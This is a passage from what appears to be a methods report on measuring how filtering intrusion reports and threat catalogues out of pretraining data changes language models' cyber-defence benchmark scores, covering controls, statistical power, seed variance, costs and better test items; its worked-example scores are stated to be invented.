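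Incomplete removal would make the loss look too small. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that left in unlabelled documents when half of the training data had no subject label. The filtered models still predicted text on the unwanted subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. Many websites copy or quote intrusion reports, and a filter could miss these copies. After filtering, the laboratory should search the remaining text for the names of known groups and malware and publish the counts.

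### What has to stay the same

Every version of the model should have its filtered text replaced from the same reserve of ordinary text, so that none does worse just because it trained on less. *Deep Ignorance* partly used harmless biology text as the replacement, but using other security text here would measure only how much more useful the removed reports are than that security text.

The models also need fine-tuning to answer in the right format. All versions should get the same examples in the same order, with no threat intelligence tasks among them. MiST's ablations suggest that practice with official labels raises weakness scores by itself, which could hide a loss from filtering. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a study of removing biological and cyber knowledge. They removed life-science material from the fine-tuning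 data, then used the same data for every model they compared.

For the cyber experiment, the fine-tuning could include exercises from other fields, such as matching a description of a plant to an entry in a numbered list of species. The models would practice reading a description and giving a code, but learn nothing about attackers.

### Three ways to state the loss

*raw loss = full − filtered*

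*loss beyond random removal = random − filtered*

*share lost = (full − filtered) / (full − floor)*

The floor is the score from guessing, or from always giving the same answer if that scores higher. The share lost is one minus the fraction that Chen and colleagues report as kept, and it can be compared across tests with different floors.

All the scores in this example are invented.

| Test | Floor | Full | Random | No reports | No catalogues | No cyber text |
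|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 2 | 30 | 29 | 17 | 26 | 6 |
| Techniques, numbers from memory | 0 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 12 | 3 |
| Weakness categories | 10 | 60 | 60 | 59 | 35 | 20 |
| Hazard proxy | 25 | 45 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 30 |

Removing the reports lowers the attribution score by 30 − 17 = 13 points, which is 12 points more than random removal does. The share lost is 13 / (30 − 2), or 46%, compared with 4% for techniques and 2% for weakness categories. The average of the three defensive tests falls by only about 5 points.

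Removing the catalogues has almost the opposite effect, with a loss of 73% on techniques and 14% on attribution. Removing all cyber text lowers attribution by 24 points, 7 more than the combined losses from removing reports (13) and catalogues (4) separately. Those 7 points could come from the removal of news and manuals, or from information that appears in both reports and catalogues and is lost only when both are removed.

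The share lost becomes unreliable when the full model barely beats the floor. If the model scored 27% on a test with a floor of 25%, a one-point fall would count as losing half its ability. The laboratory should therefore publish the raw scores too.

### A hazard test beside the defensive ones

Recognising that an intruder is stealing passwords from memory draws on some of the same knowledge as stealing them, so a lower technique score may be partly what the developer wanted. To judge whether a filter is worth using, the laboratory has to test the same models on a proxy for hazardous knowledge, such as the cyber part of WMDP, and compare the share of the score lost on each test.

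In the invented example, removing the reports takes away 46% of attribution ability but only 15% of hazardous knowledge. Removing all cyber text takes away 86% of attribution ability and 75% of hazardous knowledge. A developer might accept the larger loss for defenders because removing all cyber text reduces hazard much more, and would probably reject a filter that removed only the reports.

The hazard test would also show when a filter doesn't work. Chen and colleagues combined two classifiers, one of which had been the best at spotting harmful text in their synthetic test documents. The models they trained on the filtered corpus scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. A cyber filter that failed in the same way might leave a model just as useful to defenders, and without a hazard test its developer could mistake this for success.

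### How small a loss each benchmark could detect

All the models answer the same questions, so the laboratory can compare any two of them item by item. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong give information about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains.

Each item can be scored +1 if only the full-corpus model gets it right, −1 if only the filtered model does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the full-corpus model's accuracy minus the filtered model's. If exactly one model is right on a share *d* of the *n* items, the standard error of this average is about √(*d*/*n*).

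At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But if the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the line half the time. For the result to be significant 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

*smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n) = 2.8 × √(d / n)*

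If the models disagree on 20% of 500 items, this gives 2.8 × √(0.2 / 500) = 0.056, or 5.6 points. The table uses the same 20% for each test whose answers are marked right or wrong.

| Test | Items | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, CTIBench | 50 | 18 points |
| Attribution, AthenaBench | 100 | 12.5 points |
| Techniques, AthenaBench | 500 | 5.6 points |
| CyberSOCEval, threat intelligence part | 588 | 5.2 points |
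| Weakness, CTIBench | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| Weakness, AthenaBench | 2,000 | 2.8 points |
| Multiple choice, CTIBench | 2,500 | 2.5 points |
| Multiple choice, AthenaBench | 3,000 | 2.3 points |

Attribution is probably the task that depends most on intrusion reports, but its test has the least statistical power to detect their removal. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24% on AthenaBench's 100 attribution questions. If a filter halved that score, the test would still miss the loss more than a fifth of the time. A laboratory without access to the benchmark's private questions would have only 50 attribution questions to use.

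With 50 items, the formula slightly overstates the benchmark's ability to detect a difference. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance. On CTIBench's 50 reports, that is a 12-point difference in accuracy. If the models disagreed on ten reports, the full-corpus model would have to be right on at least nine of them for the difference to be significant.

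The technique extraction, mitigation and severity tasks give partial credit, so the laboratory would replace √*d* with the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. If that were 30 points, the laboratory could detect a difference of about 11 points with CTIBench's 60 malware descriptions. This works for scores averaged over items. For micro-F1, the laboratory would have to redraw the 60 descriptions at random many times and measure how much the difference varied.

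The 20% is a reasonable assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the item-by-item differences is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. That equals 20% when accuracy is about 28% or 72%.

Matched models might disagree much less than this, or much more. The five best fine-tuned systems in *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, differed on only 3.6% of items. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuning runs both scored 60% but shared only 20% of their predictions. If the matched models disagreed on 80% of items, every figure in the table would double.

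Item-level answers from five models on CTIBench are public, so researchers can count how often those models disagree before they train anything. But two matched models would probably disagree less than GPT-4 and Llama 3 do, so two training runs on the same corpus would be a better guide to how much disagreement to expect.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps, because part of the disagreement comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. A difference there must be about 11 points to be significant if researchers treat the two models' scores as unrelated, 8 points if they compare item by item, and 2 to 4 points if they also average over repeated answers. Averaging may help less on attribution questions if the models answer them more consistently.

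If the laboratory runs four comparisons on each of six tests, at least one of the 24 would probably look significant by chance. A standard correction for this raises the 2.8 in the formula to about 3.9, and the smallest detectable difference on 100 attribution questions to about 17.5 points. The laboratory could avoid most of this increase by naming its main comparison in advance. The obvious choice is attribution with and without intrusion reports.

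Developers will often want to show that a filter did no harm, but failing to find a difference does not show this. Maiwald and colleagues set a margin for their non-viral proteins and tested whether the change fell within it. Suppose the filtered and unfiltered models disagree on 20% of items and there is no true loss. To show that the filter lowered scores by less than 3 points, a laboratory would then need about 1,900 items, far more than any attribution test has.

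### Why one run of each model is not enough

The calculation above accounts for chance in the choice of questions and in the models' answers. Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training documents. If a laboratory trained only one model on each corpus, an item-by-item test could show that the two models differ, but not that the missing reports caused the difference.

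This variation can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating the same fine-tuning, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test.

Pretraining looks steadier when scores are averaged over several tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, with average scores of 54.0% to 54.5%. The extra training stage under study raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three runs. On a single grammar test, however, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. Scores on a single attribution test could easily be as unsteady, since the facts it covers may appear only a few times in the corpus.

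The number of runs needed for each version of the corpus depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the difference the laboratory wants to detect, Δ:

*runs per version = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²*

If attribution scores had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting a 5-point loss would take about six runs per version. Detecting a loss half that size would take four times as many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes this calculation for reinforcement learning, where runs vary a lot, and gives 16 runs for a 5-point gain and about a hundred for a 2-point gain. Using the same set of seeds for every version would reduce the number of runs needed if a seed that raises one version's score tends to raise the others' too.

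Few laboratories can afford six large runs per version, but they can measure the variation between runs on small models. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two corpora, and every run on one corpus beat every run on the other. This approach is less reliable for attribution, because a small model may score so close to the floor that its runs have little room to vary.

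### Cheaper designs

The full design is expensive for a university but cheap for a large developer. By a common rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would need

*6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion = 2.3 × 10²² operations*

Each run would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost about $75,000, given the efficiency and rental price that Maiwald and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chips. Five versions with three runs each would cost about $1.1 million.

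A team could continue pretraining an existing open model on a cyber collection, leaving out a different source in each run. The collection that Ovadia and colleagues built for MiST would be a good starting point, since it has four families of sources and they trained on a single machine with eight chips. But intrusion reports share a family with CVE records, so the team would have to separate the two. Another family includes MISP Galaxy, whose entries describe attacker groups and malware. If those entries stayed in, removing the reports might make little difference to attribution.

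The main weakness is that the starting model has already trained on many intrusion reports. To avoid this, the team could train one model on a corpus with no cyber text, then continue training copies of it with reports, with catalogues, or with both. Roland and colleagues tested this kind of branching with other subjects. It came close to full filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, measured by how well the models predicted text. Training all five versions this way would take little more compute than training one. It remains uncertain whether a model learns about attackers in the same way when it sees the reports only at the end of training.

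To confine cyber knowledge to removable parts of the network, Roland and colleagues' main method adds a small module for each subject to every layer. When the model trains on cyber text, the cyber module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Switching the module off afterwards approximates a model trained on filtered data. With one module for reports and another for catalogues, a single run would give models with both, either one or neither. Roland and colleagues replaced five separately filtered models with one such run, using a fifth of the training compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method of the same kind, which removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia.

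The versions with and without reports come from the same training run, so differences between them can't be due to the random seed. But the shared part of the network also learns something from the reports, which would make the measured loss too small. The researchers judged the method by prediction error, not by questions, and they don't know how fine-tuning would affect the separation. Their cyber text consisted of research papers. A laboratory could test the module method and true filtering on a small model, and use modules at larger sizes only if the two methods gave similar results on attribution.

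Jin and colleagues' method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge out of a finished model, so it needs no pretraining. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the old ones train on ordinary text, and then deletes the new ones.

Deleting the experts lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on the cyber part of WMDP from 46.5% to 28.2%, and its MMLU score by less than a point. The researchers also ran a version of the random-removal control on a different model, using biology instead of cyber. Deleting the new experts cut the hazard score to 64%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at about 79%.

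REX would be a poor way to measure the loss from filtering. The original Qwen model scored 57.6% on the cyber questions, and the version that kept its new experts scored 11 points lower. The version without them scored another 18 points lower, so comparing the two versions would understate the 29-point fall from the original model. REX also includes an unlearning step to clean up what the deletion leaves behind, which could introduce the side effects of unlearning. Jin and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics alongside the hazard questions, but not threat intelligence.

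### Better test items

A laboratory that trains its own models can prevent contamination by ending every version of the corpus on the same date and writing test questions from later reports. Ovadia and colleagues also call for private tests split by date. The questions should be about groups that appear in reports from before the cutoff date.

The questions should also define the labels. One CTIBench question requires the ATT&CK number for System Information Discovery and offers T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428. All five models got it wrong in the item-level answers from Alam and colleagues. The right answer, T1426, comes from ATT&CK's separate catalogue for mobile devices. The more familiar number for ordinary computers, T1082, isn't among the options.

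A better item would describe part of an attack and list ten techniques, each with its number, name and a one-sentence definition. A model would need to recognise the technique from the behaviour described, without having to remember its number. Running the same items without the definitions would show how much of any loss came only from remembering less of the catalogue. Unlike the whole catalogue, ten techniques would also fit in the short prompts that small research models can handle.

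Attribution needs far more cases. At 20% disagreement, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 630 independent questions. But several reports about the same group aren't independent, because a model that knows the group's habits will tend to get them all right. If a group has *m* reports and *r* is the correlation between results for the same group, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of

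*1 + (m − 1) × r*

If the correlation were 0.2, a figure invented for illustration, a test with three reports per group would need about 880 questions, and one with ten per group would need about 1,760. Covering many groups is therefore better than collecting many reports on a few famous ones. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) shows that this kind of grouping matters in practice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten were too close to separate reliably. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised that to six.

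The reports should leave out malware names as well as group names. For small models, each question could offer five groups from the same country with similar victims, so that general knowledge from the news wouldn't be enough to pick the right one. The same questions would work for open-book testing if the laboratory limited the search to reports from before the cutoff.

Some models will be too weak for any of these questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical questions to show whether filtering had worked. It instead measured how well those models predicted held-out medical papers, and used biology papers to check for damage to a neighbouring subject. A cyber version could use new intrusion reports in place of the medical papers and system administration guides in place of the biology papers.

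Averaging over a whole report might hide the loss, though. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module, the extra error fell mostly on a small number of specialist words. In an intrusion report, those words would include the name of the group responsible. The laboratory could therefore give the model a report up to the point where the group's name appears, provided nothing earlier reveals it, and record the probability the model assigns to the correct name. Even a small model would give a usable number for every report, and that number could fall noticeably before the model started getting attribution questions wrong.
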